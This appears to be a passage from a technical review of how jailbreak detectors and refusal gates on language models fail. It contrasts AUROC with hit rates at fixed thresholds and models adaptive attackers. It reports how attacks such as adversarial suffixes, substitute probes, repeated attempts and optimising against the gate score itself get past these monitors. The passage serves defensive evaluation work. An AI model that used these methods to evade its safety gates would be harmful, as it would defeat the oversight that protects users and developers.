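Adding the same number to every score leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but it can move many prompts across a fixed threshold θ. Shire and Kim (2026) found something close to this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* when they replaced the model under a linear probe and kept the probe, θ and test prompts the same.

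Replacing the base version of Mistral 7B with its instruction-tuned version raised the false-alarm rate from 1.01% to 15.12% and the hit rate from 40% to 79%, but changed the AUROC by only 0.0058. Moving from the first instruction-tuned release to the second shifted the scores the other way. The hit rate fell from 74% to 37%, and the AUROC by 0.0043. A developer who checked only the AUROC after either update would have seen almost no change.

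### Detection by attack family

In a static evaluation, Tehabsim and colleagues measured detection separately for 12 families of published jailbreaks, most named after the method that produced the prompts. They set θ on real users' prompts instead of curated ones. One detector, MTK, scores prompts against a set of reference prompts. The table gives its AUROC and its hit rate at the 5% budget.

| Family | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
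|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.942 / 11.4% | 0.918 / 0.2% | 0.981 / 100% | 0.850 / 2.6% |
| Zulu | 0.902 / 3.4% | 0.975 / 75.2% | 0.958 / 68.8% | 0.866 / 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 0.969 / 93.6% | 0.984 / 95.6% | 0.925 / 10.8% | 0.961 / 74.4% |
| PAIR | 0.936 / 76.8% | 0.956 / 82.8% | 0.977 / 90.6% | 0.939 / 72.6% |
| Mean of all 12 | 0.935 / 57.0% | 0.962 / 74.2% | 0.943 / 60.8% | 0.912 / 55.4% |

On Llama 2, SAA and PAIR have almost the same AUROC, but MTK catches 11% of SAA attacks and 77% of PAIR attacks. If the scores for attacks and benign prompts each followed a bell curve, MTK would catch about 73% of SAA attacks at the same AUROC and false-alarm rate.

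The SAA scores on Llama 2 are packed together just below θ, much like those of the last gate in the table of invented gates. As the realised false-alarm rate rises from 5.4% to 7.6%, detection rises from 11.4% to 100%. Lowering the threshold across this narrow band adds 11 false alarms on 500 benign test prompts and catches 443 more of the 500 SAA prompts. A slightly different calibration sample could therefore change the detection rate a lot. The miss on Llama 3 is more stable.

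All the SAA prompts contain the same underlying request, so the researchers repeated the test with 850 different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of these on Llama 2 and 0.7% on Llama 3. Without the suffix that SAA adds, MTK caught 93.5% and 96.9%, so the suffix caused most of the misses.

Other detectors had similar gaps. Of 16 combinations of internal detector and model, 11 had at least one sizeable family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a hit rate below 20%. Nine still did with SAA excluded.

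### What is left at a 1% budget

Some operators need a stricter budget than 5%. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a product by its makers, sets the limit at 1% because operators report that users start ignoring or bypassing a detector above roughly that rate. The table compares average detection on Llama 2 across the 12 families at the two budgets.

| Detector on Llama 2 | Mean AUROC | Hit rate at 5% budget | Hit rate at 1% budget |
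|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| GradSafe | 0.937 | 69.7% | 22.0% |
| MTK | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 48.8% | 7.9% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.574 | 25.2% | 17.1% |

Windowed perplexity ranks prompts little better than chance on average. At the 1% budget, it still catches more attacks than MTK or HiddenDetect, partly because it catches every SAA prompt while the four internal detectors catch none.

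At the 1% false-alarm budget, the linear probe on Llama 3 had the best average detection rate of any internal detector, 41.6%. MTK had a higher AUROC on that model, 0.962 against 0.938, but caught only 17.4%. These figures are less precise than the ones at 5%, because 1% of 500 benign test prompts is about five false alarms.

Tehabsim and colleagues count the attack prompts that a detector flags, but a missed prompt doesn't necessarily lead to harm. When they checked 40 replies that a standard benchmark had marked as harmful, only three met their stricter test of actionable harm.

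### Poor ranking or a poorly placed threshold

A low hit rate can come from poor ranking. On Llama 3, HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA is 0.09, so a random benign prompt usually scores higher than a random SAA prompt. Any θ low enough to catch many of these attacks would also flag most benign prompts.

MTK's AUROC for the same family is 0.918, and Tehabsim and colleagues call its misses an operating-point failure. MTK generally scores attacks above benign prompts, but nearly all the attacks score below the few benign prompts that determine θ. The developer hasn't necessarily set θ wrongly, because catching these attacks may require more false alarms than the budget allows.

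The threshold θ is too high when the gate produces far fewer false alarms than the deployer would accept. Lowering it then catches more harmful prompts while keeping false alarms within the budget. In the second Mistral update, for example, the false-alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of its intended level. In another group of updates, Shire and Kim found that re-setting θ on stored benign prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target without new labels.

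Developers can tell these cases apart by measuring the realised false-alarm rate, then recalibrating the threshold and measuring the hit rate. If the hit rate is still low at the intended false-alarm budget, the scores themselves need to change.

### Moving coverage between families

Changing MTK's scores can shift its misses from one family to another. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA, then recalibrated θ to the same 5% budget.

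| Model | SAA hit rate, before → after | Mean of the other 11 families, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.0% → 70.6% | 61.0% → 56.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% → 100% | 78.5% → 72.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.8% → 32.4% | 47.2% → 9.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 1.1% → 100% | 56.3% → 49.2% |

Each figure is an average over three reference sets, so the starting values differ from those in the earlier table. On three models, MTK began detecting most or all of the SAA prompts and lost a few percentage points on the other families. On Mistral, it detected fewer SAA prompts and lost most of its detection of the other families. As a control, the researchers replaced the same number of references with ordinary harmful prompts. This left SAA detection near zero on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna, so the large gains came from the kind of prompt added.

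Chance can also have a large effect on detection. When only the reference prompts were redrawn on Mistral, SAA detection ranged from 0% to 100%. But average AUROC varied relatively little across 50 random seeds, which also changed other parts of the test. The seeds in MTK's released settings ranked first by AUROC on three models and second on the fourth, so a developer who tested only those seeds would have got an unusually favourable result.

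CAST's gate might have the same problem, because its condition vector also depends on the prompts used to build it. Anyone who retrains CAST on newly missed attacks should at least check that earlier attacks still score above θ.

### Gao's audit of monitors for agents

Gao tested monitors on individual prompts and on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The earlier monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 and 64% detection judged whether individual prompts were high-stakes. Its actual false-alarm rate was 0.7%, well under the 5% budget, because Gao had only 69 negative calibration examples and set a cautious threshold to allow for this. A less cautious threshold would probably have detected more high-stakes prompts.

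The agent results were much worse. In the AgentDojo test, tools return results containing hidden instructions. Gao's monitors read the agent's activations just after such a result and predicted whether the agent would follow the instruction. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 but, at the 5% budget, detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction at least once.

The two figures differ partly because the AUROC compares individual attempts, whereas the detection figure counts whole cases. Gao planned ten attempts at each case, and θ had to keep false alarms low across all of them. Gao also labels the result as having insufficient support, because it had fewer than the 40 unsafe cases the plan required.

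When both AUROC and detection are measured by case, the gap between them is smaller, but detection is still poor. The main activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.803 but detected only two of the 38 cases at the 5% false-alarm budget. At the 10% budget it detected 20, but its actual false-alarm rate was 18.7%. On a separate web-browsing test, Gao set no threshold because 23 benign calibration cases were too few.

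### False alarms per prompt and per task

A benign task with several checks has several chances to trigger an alarm. If each of n checks has a false-alarm rate of p and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5%, this is 23% for five checks, 40% for ten and 64% for 20. A gate like CAST's checks each prompt only once, but a conversation with ten prompts still gets ten checks.

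To keep the chance of an alarm in a ten-prompt conversation at 5%, p would have to be about 0.5%. In the bell-curve example, that would lower the hit rate on each harmful prompt from 75% to about 40%.

The checks are unlikely to be independent, since someone who asks one question about overdoses may well ask another. Gao shows that without independence, the rate per task can be anything from p to np (or 100%, if np is larger). For ten checks at 5%, the rate per task is 5% if the same tasks trigger every alarm and 50% if no task triggers more than one. More data on individual prompts cannot narrow this range, because it does not show which alarms fall in the same task.

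A developer can avoid the problem by calibrating on whole conversations. The developer takes the highest gate score from each benign conversation and sets θ so that only 5% of these maximum scores exceed it. Gao's thresholds use maximum scores in this way. The developer also needs to count hits per conversation, because a user who spreads a harmful task over several prompts gives the gate several chances to detect it.

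### Frozen thresholds when the prompts change

Thresholds can also fail when the model stays the same but the prompts come from a new source. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, the best threshold for classifiers of malicious prompts ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets.

*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied a harmfulness score based on the model's attention. On new prompts from its training source, the score had an AUROC of 0.985 and an F1 of 0.925. On WildJailbreak, a different set of prompts, the AUROC fell to 0.850 and the F1 at the same threshold fell to 0.559.

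Much of the fall in F1 may reflect a different mix of harmful and benign prompts. When the researchers reweighted the data to count both groups equally, a threshold chosen on the original source achieved an F1 of 0.790, close to the best possible 0.796. But a threshold set from a false-alarm budget transferred badly, catching 3% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, compared with 25% for a threshold set on the new data.

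Luo and colleagues also put 100 harmful requests into fixed jailbreak templates, and Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 27 of them. With θ set for 5% false alarms, the filter caught 31 of the 73 attacks that would have failed anyway and only four of the 27 that succeeded. It therefore caught 35% of the attacks but reduced harmful answers by only 15%. The earlier composition formula would have predicted a 35% reduction, because it assumes that caught and missed attacks are equally likely to succeed. With θ set for 1% false alarms, the filter caught nothing because θ was above every score.

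The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 27 successes, judged by another model, and the pattern may not be general. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) found that missed attacks succeeded about as often as caught ones. Those tests covered prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in text that the model will read, and the detectors took text as input instead of activations.

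Biswas set each threshold for 1% false alarms on clean prompts and then applied it to documents. The hardest attacks were instructions that diverted the model from its task without containing anything harmful. A language model acting as judge missed 80.5% of them despite an AUROC of 0.909. Its false-alarm rate was only 0.1%, so there was room to lower θ, and Biswas attributes the failure entirely to the threshold. But we can't tell from an AUROC of 0.909 how many more attacks the judge would catch at a 1% false-alarm rate, as the SAA results show.

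A detector called ProtectAI-v2 fired on 40% of the benign documents and still missed 69% of these attacks. Its AUROC was 0.42. When Biswas reset θ to give 1% false alarms on the new documents, the detector missed 99% of the attacks.

Another detector, Prompt-Guard-2, caught 78% of documents with hidden scams and misinformation, with an AUROC of 0.894, but its false-alarm rate had risen from 1% to 14.5%. At an actual false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught only 32%.

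Activation probes can also rank prompts poorly. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), probes had AUROCs of at least 0.996 on a broad contrast between harmful and benign prompts, but their AUROCs fell by 0.165 to 0.344 on closely matched prompts. Error rates were still 23% to 33% after a new threshold was chosen using labelled matched examples.

### What fixed prompts can still establish

Fixed prompts are still a sound way to measure false alarms if they come from the deployer's own traffic. They can also show whether a gate works on unfamiliar sources. *Latent Undertow* (2026) held out each of 29 datasets in turn, training probes on the other 28 and testing them on the one left out. The best average AUROC was 0.918, compared with 0.998 on data from familiar sources.

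A fixed test can also show whether a gate adds anything to the model's own refusals. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many benign prompts as the model refused unaided. At that false-alarm rate, the monitors were no better at catching harmful prompts than the model's own refusals.

Poor results on published attacks are strong evidence of weakness, since anyone can reuse those prompts. MTK caught an average of 74% of attacks on Llama 3 across attack families, but an attacker using only SAA would have got past it 99.8% of the time. Among families that produce harmful answers, the lowest detection rate is therefore a better guide to security than the average. Even that rate is optimistic, because an attacker who can test prompts against the gate is not limited to the published families.

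## How an attacker who targets the threshold changes the ROC curve

A static ROC curve comes from varying the threshold θ over two fixed sets of scores, one for benign prompts and one for harmful prompts. An adaptive attacker chooses harmful prompts after the developer has set θ, so the harmful scores depend on θ and the static curve no longer gives the true hit rate.

### Defining the adaptive ROC curve

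Write A(θ) for the false-alarm rate at threshold θ, and H(θ) for the static hit rate.

An attacker who wants an answer to a harmful request x doesn't have to submit x itself. Let B(x) be the set of prompts that the attacker could find within some budget of time and effort, and that would get a harmful answer if the gate stayed off. The attacker gets through if any of these prompts scores θ or less. The gate stops the request only if even the lowest-scoring one is above θ, so the adaptive hit rate is:

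H*(θ) = share of harmful requests for which the lowest score in B(x) is above θ

The adaptive ROC curve plots H*(θ) against A(θ). Benign users aren't aiming for a particular score, so A(θ) stays the same. The adaptive curve can't rise above the static one if the original prompts are among the attacker's options.

Without the condition that the answer be harmful, the definition would be trivial to meet, because anyone can get a low score by asking a harmless question, such as one about bread. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts an attack as evading a monitor only if the model's response is harmful.

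H* is much harder to measure than H. A developer can estimate H by scoring a sample of prompts, but H* depends on the lowest score among prompts that nobody can list in full. A test with real attacks gives only an upper limit on H*, because even if the attacks fail, the testers may have missed a prompt that would have worked.

### Reading hits at θ + b

In the simplest case, an attacker can lower the score of any harmful request by up to b and still get a harmful answer. A request that would have scored s can then score s − b. The gate catches it only if s − b > θ, which is the same as s > θ + b:

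H*(θ) = H(θ + b)

The developer can therefore read the adaptive hit rate from the static data at θ + b, and false alarms at θ. In the earlier table of 20 invented scores, θ = 0.65 gave seven hits and one false alarm. If b is 0.10, only the five harmful prompts scoring above 0.75 remain hits. Lowering θ to 0.55 restores the seven hits but causes two false alarms.

The next table applies this to the earlier two-bell-curve example.

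| False-alarm rate | θ | Hit rate, no attack | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 22% | 10% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 50% | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 75% | 57% | 37% | 9% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 85% | 71% | 52% | 17% |

With b = 1, the hit rate at 1% false alarms falls from 50% to 16%. To get back to 50%, the developer would have to lower θ to 1.33, which would raise the false-alarm rate to 9.2%. The area under the curve falls from 0.95 to 0.83. The hit rate falls by the largest proportion when the allowed false-alarm rate is low, because a high θ catches only the highest-scoring harmful prompts even before the attack.

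Real attacks are unlikely to lower every score by the same amount. If b varies between requests, the gate catches those whose s − b is still above θ. Attackers also have no reason to use all of b when a smaller reduction is enough, so their prompts may cluster just below θ instead of forming a shifted bell curve.

A limit on b is only one way to model the attacker's constraints. Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*, instead charge the attacker for changing the distribution of harmful messages, and the price rises with the size of the change. The detector in their basic model uses a Neyman–Pearson threshold and doesn't anticipate the attack. They prove that the attacker's best strategy leaves benign messages alone and moves harmful ones out of the region where the detector fires. Their result implies a simple formula for the odds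 of detection:

H* / (1 − H*) = e^(−1/λ) × H / (1 − H)

λ measures how much distortion hurts the attacker relative to the benefit of evading detection. If H is 50%, the adaptive hit rate is 27% at λ = 1 and 12% at λ = 0.5. It falls to zero as λ approaches zero and returns to H as λ becomes very large. The two models use different constraints, but in both the developer needs to know how hard evasion is, which the developer can't learn from benign data.

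### Why the failure is silent

Suppose 100 of 100,000 prompts are harmful, and θ gives a false alarm rate of 1%. Without an attack, the gate in the bell-curve example fires on 50 harmful prompts and 999 benign ones, for a total of 1,049 alarms. With b = 1, it fires on 16 harmful prompts and the same 999 benign ones, for a total of 1,015. The drop of 34 is about as much as the number of false alarms varies by chance, so a developer watching the alarm count would probably not notice the change.

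Recalibrating on benign traffic wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the benign scores haven't changed. The false-alarm rate would still be 1%, so θ would appear to be correctly set. A test on stored harmful prompts would also miss the problem, since the hit rate would still be 50%.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004) reports this pattern in a spam filter tested on 481 spam emails and 2,412 legitimate ones. The filter originally missed 94 spam emails and wrongly flagged two legitimate ones. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words per email, the filter missed all 481 spam emails. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408. It still wrongly flagged only two legitimate emails in both cases.

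A developer could look for misses by labelling a random sample of the prompts on which the gate didn't fire, but the sample would need to be far larger than 1,000 to reveal an attack. In the example above, 1,000 such prompts would contain on average about 0.5 harmful prompts without an attack and 0.8 with one. Reports of misuse or a separate check on the model's replies could reveal the problem sooner, because neither depends on the gate score.

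### When lowering the threshold helps

If attackers can freely reach any score, lowering θ only changes the score they aim for. Lowering it enough to raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5% would not stop any more of their requests.

*Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, by Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, models attackers who stay just below the threshold of a network intrusion detector. For two detectors, one for password guessing and one for a type of Skype traffic, the defender's expected loss differed little between the best single threshold against such attackers and a threshold chosen as if they didn't exist.

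Lowering θ helps when evasion takes effort. Dalvi and colleagues gave their simulated spammer a gain of 20 for each email that got through and a loss of 1 for each added word, so an email that needed more than 20 added words wasn't worth disguising. A stricter threshold would have pushed more emails past that limit.

The defender also benefits when a low-scoring request is less useful to the attacker. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a spammer who removes a link to malware. The message may then pass the filter, but it no longer serves its purpose. In the password example of Lisý and colleagues, an attacker facing a lower threshold has to make fewer guesses per second to stay undetected. The attack then does less harm, so a lower threshold can be worthwhile even if the hit rate stays the same.

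If a refusal gate's score tracks the harmful content of a request, an attacker may have to ask for something vaguer or less dangerous to lower it. If the score mainly tracks wording, the attacker may be able to lower it without changing what they ask for. The published SAA attacks described earlier suggest that this can happen, since adding a suffix to harmful requests got most of them past one detector.

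Even when evasion has a fixed limit, raising θ may be the best response. In the table, we apply the cost rule again, using hit rates under attack, one harmful prompt in 1,000, and b = 1.

| Cost of a miss (false alarm = 1) | Best θ on the static curve | False alarms / hits | Best θ on the adaptive curve | False alarms / hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.15 | 1.6% / 20% | 2.40 | 0.8% / 14% |
| 1,000 | 1.16 | 12% / 56% | 0.66 | 25% / 75% |

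The developer should raise θ when a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, because the extra hits near the old threshold no longer justify the extra false alarms. At a ratio of 1,000, the extra hits still justify the false alarms, and the developer should lower θ. The switch happens at a ratio of about 210. At a ratio of 100, the gate was expected to reduce the total harm from misses and false alarms by 41% compared with no gate, but under attack even the better threshold reduces it by only 6%.

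Developers can't find the best new θ by replaying old attacks. If logged attacks cluster just below the current θ, a slightly lower threshold will seem to catch nearly all of them, but attackers would have written different prompts for that threshold. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) addresses this problem with Stackelberg regret, which compares a classifier's losses with those the best fixed classifier would have had, given how people would have responded to it. The paper assumes that the defender doesn't know how hard evasion is for each person. Developers usually don't know this either, so they have to guess b.

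### What the attacker knows

Attackers who know nothing about the gate may be skilled at getting harmful answers from the model, and they may still get past the gate by chance. They don't choose prompts for their scores, so a static test with similar prompts can estimate the hit rate.

Aremu and colleagues call an attack adaptive only if the attacker uses the output of the monitor, or of a similar one, to create or select prompts. Under this definition, someone who rewords a prompt after the model refuses isn't adapting to the monitor, because the monitor in the paper works silently. A refusal gate's decision, by contrast, affects the reply, so the attacker learns something about the prompt's score from each refusal.

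A refusal gives the attacker incomplete information, because it doesn't show how far the score was above θ, and the model may have refused without the gate. A fixed refusal message reveals more than steering does, because attackers can learn to recognise it and tell the gate's decisions from the model's own. This is a modest reason to use steering or to vary the message.

Attackers can sometimes learn a lot from a classifier's decisions alone. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek studied attackers who lack perfect knowledge of a spam filter and developed efficient ways for them to learn enough about linear classifiers to evade them. Their result doesn't apply directly to refusal gates, because a linear probe is linear in the model's activations but not in the attacker's text. But it suggests that a developer shouldn't rely on hiding the score from attackers. Hardt and colleagues reach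 a similar conclusion about secrecy in general, since details can leak and outsiders can learn from a classifier's decisions.

An attacker with an exact copy of the model, the gate and θ can check every score privately. Aremu and colleagues point out that any prompt that evades the copy will then also evade the real system. This is a realistic concern when a developer publishes the gate with an open model, as Lee and colleagues did with CAST's layers and thresholds.

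Other attackers who know the method but not the exact gate can build a substitute, but its scores will differ somewhat from the real ones. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) notes that an input that barely passes a substitute may rarely pass the real classifier. The attacker therefore needs a safety margin, which uses up part of b. In the bell-curve example, an attacker with b = 1 who needs a margin of 0.5 can reliably get a prompt past the gate only if it started within 0.5 of θ, so the gate catches 31% instead of 16%.

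Hiding a gate's details is less useful the more easily others can reproduce them. An independently trained activation probe may find much the same direction as the original. When Aremu and colleagues tuned attacks against one such substitute, evasion of the real probe rose from 75% to 93%. *Strategic Classification in the Dark (2021)* studies a theoretical version of this situation, in which people must estimate an unpublished classifier from samples of its decisions.

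### Repeated attempts

A gate with a high hit rate can still fail against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has the same hit rate h and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one miss in n attempts is:

1 − hⁿ

With a 95% hit rate, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one miss. To reduce that chance to 5%, the gate needs a hit rate of about 99.7%. In the bell-curve example without any score reduction, a 95% hit rate comes with a 25% false-alarm rate, and a 99.7% hit rate with a 68% false-alarm rate.

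If a fixed message blocks every prompt on which the gate fires, and the model gives a harmful answer to half the prompts the gate misses, each attempt has a 2.5% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is 40%.

Attempts are unlikely to be independent. A gate like CAST's gives the same prompt the same score every time, so repeating a prompt gains nothing. Different versions of a request may also share the features that make it easy or hard to detect. Suppose the gate catches every version of 90% of requests and half the attempts on the other 10%. The average hit rate is still 95%, but after 20 attempts per request the attacker has succeeded on only about 10% of requests.

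Feedback has the opposite effect, because an attacker who learns from refusals may write lower-scoring prompts over successive attempts. The chance of a miss can then grow faster than the formula predicts. Aremu and colleagues note that without feedback from the monitor, the chance of evading it on any single attempt doesn't improve. The chance of at least one success still rises with the number of attempts.

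Consistency also has a drawback for the defender, because a prompt that passes a fixed gate once will pass again until the developer changes the gate, θ or the model. If the prompt becomes public, people who did no work to find it can use it, which lowers the average effort per person.

Limits on each account can reduce the number of useful attempts. If the provider suspends an account after three alarms, an attacker gets through only if the detector misses an attempt before the third alarm. At a 95% hit rate, the chance of this is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. With five accounts under the same limit, it rises to 54%.

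A strict limit can hurt benign users too. In the earlier example of ten sensitive queries, each with a 20% chance of a false alarm, the user has a 32% chance of reaching three alarms. The provider should therefore have a person review the prompts before suspending the account, or set the limit according to how often the account asks about sensitive subjects.

Suspension can also deter people from trying. In the model of Lisý and colleagues, an attacker gains a reward r when undetected and pays a penalty p when detected, so an attack is worthwhile only if:

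(1 − h) × r > h × p

At a 50% hit rate, a penalty slightly larger than the reward makes attacking pointless. At the adaptive hit rate of 16%, it must be more than five times the reward. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2017) interprets the penalty for being detected as the value of future attacks the attacker can no longer make. That penalty may be close to zero for an attacker who can easily open another account. Account limits also don't affect attempts on a private copy, since the provider never sees them.

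### Who moves first

In a Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a classifier first and the attacker responds to it. In a simultaneous game, both sides choose at the same time without knowing the other's choice. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own.

*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) lists three conditions under which a defender can safely play a Nash equilibrium. The attacker must play rationally, the equilibrium must be unique, and the attacker must have no information about the defender's classifier. An attacker who can probe the classifier violates the last condition. Users of a refusal gate can see its refusals, so the Stackelberg model fits it better. H*(θ) has the same structure, since the developer chooses θ first and the attacker then responds.

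No single threshold is stable when the developer and attackers choose simultaneously. If attackers aim just below θ, the developer gains by lowering it slightly. Attackers then aim lower, and the developer follows until the harm from false alarms outweighs the benefit of the hits. The developer then does better to raise θ again, which lets attackers return to higher-scoring prompts. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender in their simultaneous game has to choose randomly among several thresholds. Attackers in that game imitate the distribution of normal behavior, but only over the range where attacks gain the most.

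Dalvi and colleagues saw a similar cycle in their spam filter. After each round, the filter learned to treat the words that the spammer had added as weaker evidence of legitimate email. When the spammer stopped using those words, the filter began to treat them as stronger evidence again, and they became useful to the spammer again. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels.

Their results also show how much a defender can gain from knowing the attacker's strategy. A filter that accounted for the added words flagged no legitimate emails and missed 93 spam emails, compared with 481 for the ordinary filter. But the researchers had given it the spammer's exact costs and options. It could also change how it interpreted each word, which a developer can't do by moving θ.

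Hardt and colleagues show that moving a threshold can sometimes be enough to counter people who adapt to it. In their model, people can change their features to gain acceptance, for example by buying books because a school uses the number of books at home to predict success. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so people will make changes that cost up to 2 to get it. When the cost of changing has a suitable form, the defender can do nearly as well as possible by finding the best cutoff on the original data and publishing one 2 units stricter. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which raising the cutoff from 50 to 52 restores perfect accuracy.

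This resembles lowering θ by b, but benign users differ from the deserving applicants in the school example, who can also change their features to meet the stricter cutoff. If benign users could also lower their scores by 1, a gate with θ = 1.33 would return to a 50% hit rate and 1% false alarms. They have little reason to try, so the false-alarm rate is 9.2%.

Brückner and Scheffer's spam model supports this assumption. Although it treats all senders as one player, it predicted that, at the setting that allowed the most changes, senders would add or delete an average of about 32 words per spam email and only 3 per legitimate one. Brückner and Scheffer mention newsletter senders, who have to avoid triggering filters, as a possible exception. Some benign users of a gated model may also learn to reword questions after a refusal, but the refusal has already delayed them.

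### Are real attackers this capable?

The adaptive hit rate assumes that attackers find the best prompt available within their budget. Many won't, and most people who send harmful prompts to a chatbot may not even know it has a gate. Dalvi and colleagues call optimal play by the opponent a highly unrealistic assumption in their setting. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) aims to replace the perfectly rational agent of strategic classification with a more realistic one.

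Planning for the worst case can also make a classifier perform worse. Brückner and Scheffer trained spam filters on old emails and tested them on later ones written by real spammers. They compared a filter designed for a purely destructive opponent with a Stackelberg filter designed for a sender who wanted messages delivered. Among the comparisons with a statistically significant difference, the Stackelberg filter did better in 48 and worse in 9.

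But ordinary logistic regression, which ignores attackers, did worse still. It lost to the same Stackelberg filter in 57 comparisons and won in 5. The Stackelberg filter was about even with one based on simultaneous play, with 16 wins and 14 losses, so anticipating attackers' responses mattered far more than the order of moves. Hardt and colleagues also found that their method beat a standard classifier on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, even when there was little gaming and they had considerably misjudged the effort it took.

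A weaker attacker can be represented by a smaller b, and a mixed population by a weighted average. If a share g of harmful prompts comes from adaptive attackers, the overall hit rate is:

g × H(θ + b) + (1 − g) × H(θ)

At 1% false alarms and b = 1, the overall hit rate is 47% if one harmful prompt in ten is adaptive, only slightly below the static 50%. But the gate could prevent much less harm than this average suggests if adaptive prompts are more dangerous than the rest. They may be, because the people who work hardest to get past a gate may have the most harmful plans. If their 10% of prompts accounted for half the potential harm, the gate would prevent only 33% of the total.

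Some attackers can also do more than their own skills allow by using automated tools or prompts that others have found. The earlier finding that adaptive attacks broke 12 published defences shows what capable attackers can do, but not how many users will try. A developer who expects mostly casual misuse can reasonably give the static curve more weight. The adaptive curve is the better guide for a gate that protects against rare but severe harm, because a single capable attacker may cause that harm.

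A developer can test the threshold against several types of attacker. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers* (2017) proposes testing classifiers against simulated attacks while they are still being designed, and *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* specifies each attacker's goal, knowledge and ability to change inputs. For a refusal gate, the developer would measure the hit rate at the chosen θ for attackers with different levels of knowledge and numbers of attempts, while holding the false-alarm rate fixed.

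## What adaptive tests of steering gates have found

Few researchers have attacked a steering gate using knowledge of how it works. Their results range from no misses to complete failure, and Bosco and Srinivasan report both extremes for the same Falcon-Mamba gate.

### Attacks on the Falcon-Mamba and Mistral gates

In their best-known test, the attacker knew the refusal vector, the steered layers and the steering strength, and tuned a separate prompt for each of 100 harmful requests with the steering switched on. The gate fired on all 100 prompts. Llama Guard 3 classified one reply as harmful, compared with 15 when the same prompts went to the model without the gate.

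The same kind of attack was much more effective against Mistral 7B. Over three runs of 100 prompts, attack success against the gated model was 3.7% when the attacker ignored the defence and 15.3% when the attacker tuned prompts with the steering on. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google, judged whether these attacks succeeded. Steering every prompt regardless of its score kept attack success at 2.3%, so the adapted prompts mostly succeeded by weakening the gate rather than by resisting the refusal vector. Bosco and Srinivasan explain that the prompts lowered the gate scores at some layers, so the system steered at fewer layers.

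Neither attack directly targeted the gate score. When the researchers targeted it on Falcon-Mamba, the gate went from firing on every harmful prompt to firing on none. Attack success rose to 95.0%, about the same as with no gate. The paper's abstract includes the 1.0% result but not this one.

| Gate | What the attacker worked against | Attack success, not adapted | Attack success, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
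| Falcon-Mamba | the steering | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Mistral 7B | the steering | 3.7% | 15.3% |
| Falcon-Mamba | the gate score | 6.7% | 95.0% |

The 1.0% figure can't be the worst case, even for attackers who don't target the gate score. Prompts tuned without regard to the defence succeeded 6.0% of the time against the same gate, and the published roleplay jailbreaks described earlier succeeded 30%.

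### What 100 hits out of 100 show

If the gate's true hit rate on prompts from this attack is h, the chance of 100 hits in a row is h¹⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when h is 97.0%, so the test gives 95% confidence that the true rate is above roughly 97%.

The evidence about dangerous prompts is weaker. The adaptive hit rate defined earlier counts only prompts that would get a harmful answer if the gate stayed off, and only 15 of the 100 prompts met that condition. All 15 were hits, which is consistent with a true hit rate as low as 82%.

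Both limits apply only to prompts that this search produces. They don't cover prompts from the attack on the gate score, all of which got past the same gate.

### Why the results differ

Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that Falcon-Mamba's gate is more robust than Mistral's. Falcon-Mamba has no attention, so its architecture may play a part, but their other results suggest that the attacker's target matters more. An attacker who targets the steering has no direct reason to lower the gate score. The score fell anyway on Mistral, but on Falcon-Mamba it stayed above θ until the attacker targeted the score.

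A model's lack of attention doesn't reliably protect its gate. On RWKV-6, another model without attention, the gate fired on all the plain harmful prompts but on none of them when the researchers put them in a published jailbreak template, which they hadn't adapted to the gate.

The attacks also differed in strength. By Llama Guard's classification, the adapted prompts succeeded 15% of the time on the unprotected Falcon-Mamba and 42% on the unprotected Mistral. Prompts tuned without regard to the defence did better on Falcon-Mamba, at 22%, but with samples of 100 the difference could be due to chance. The search may have worked poorly on that model.

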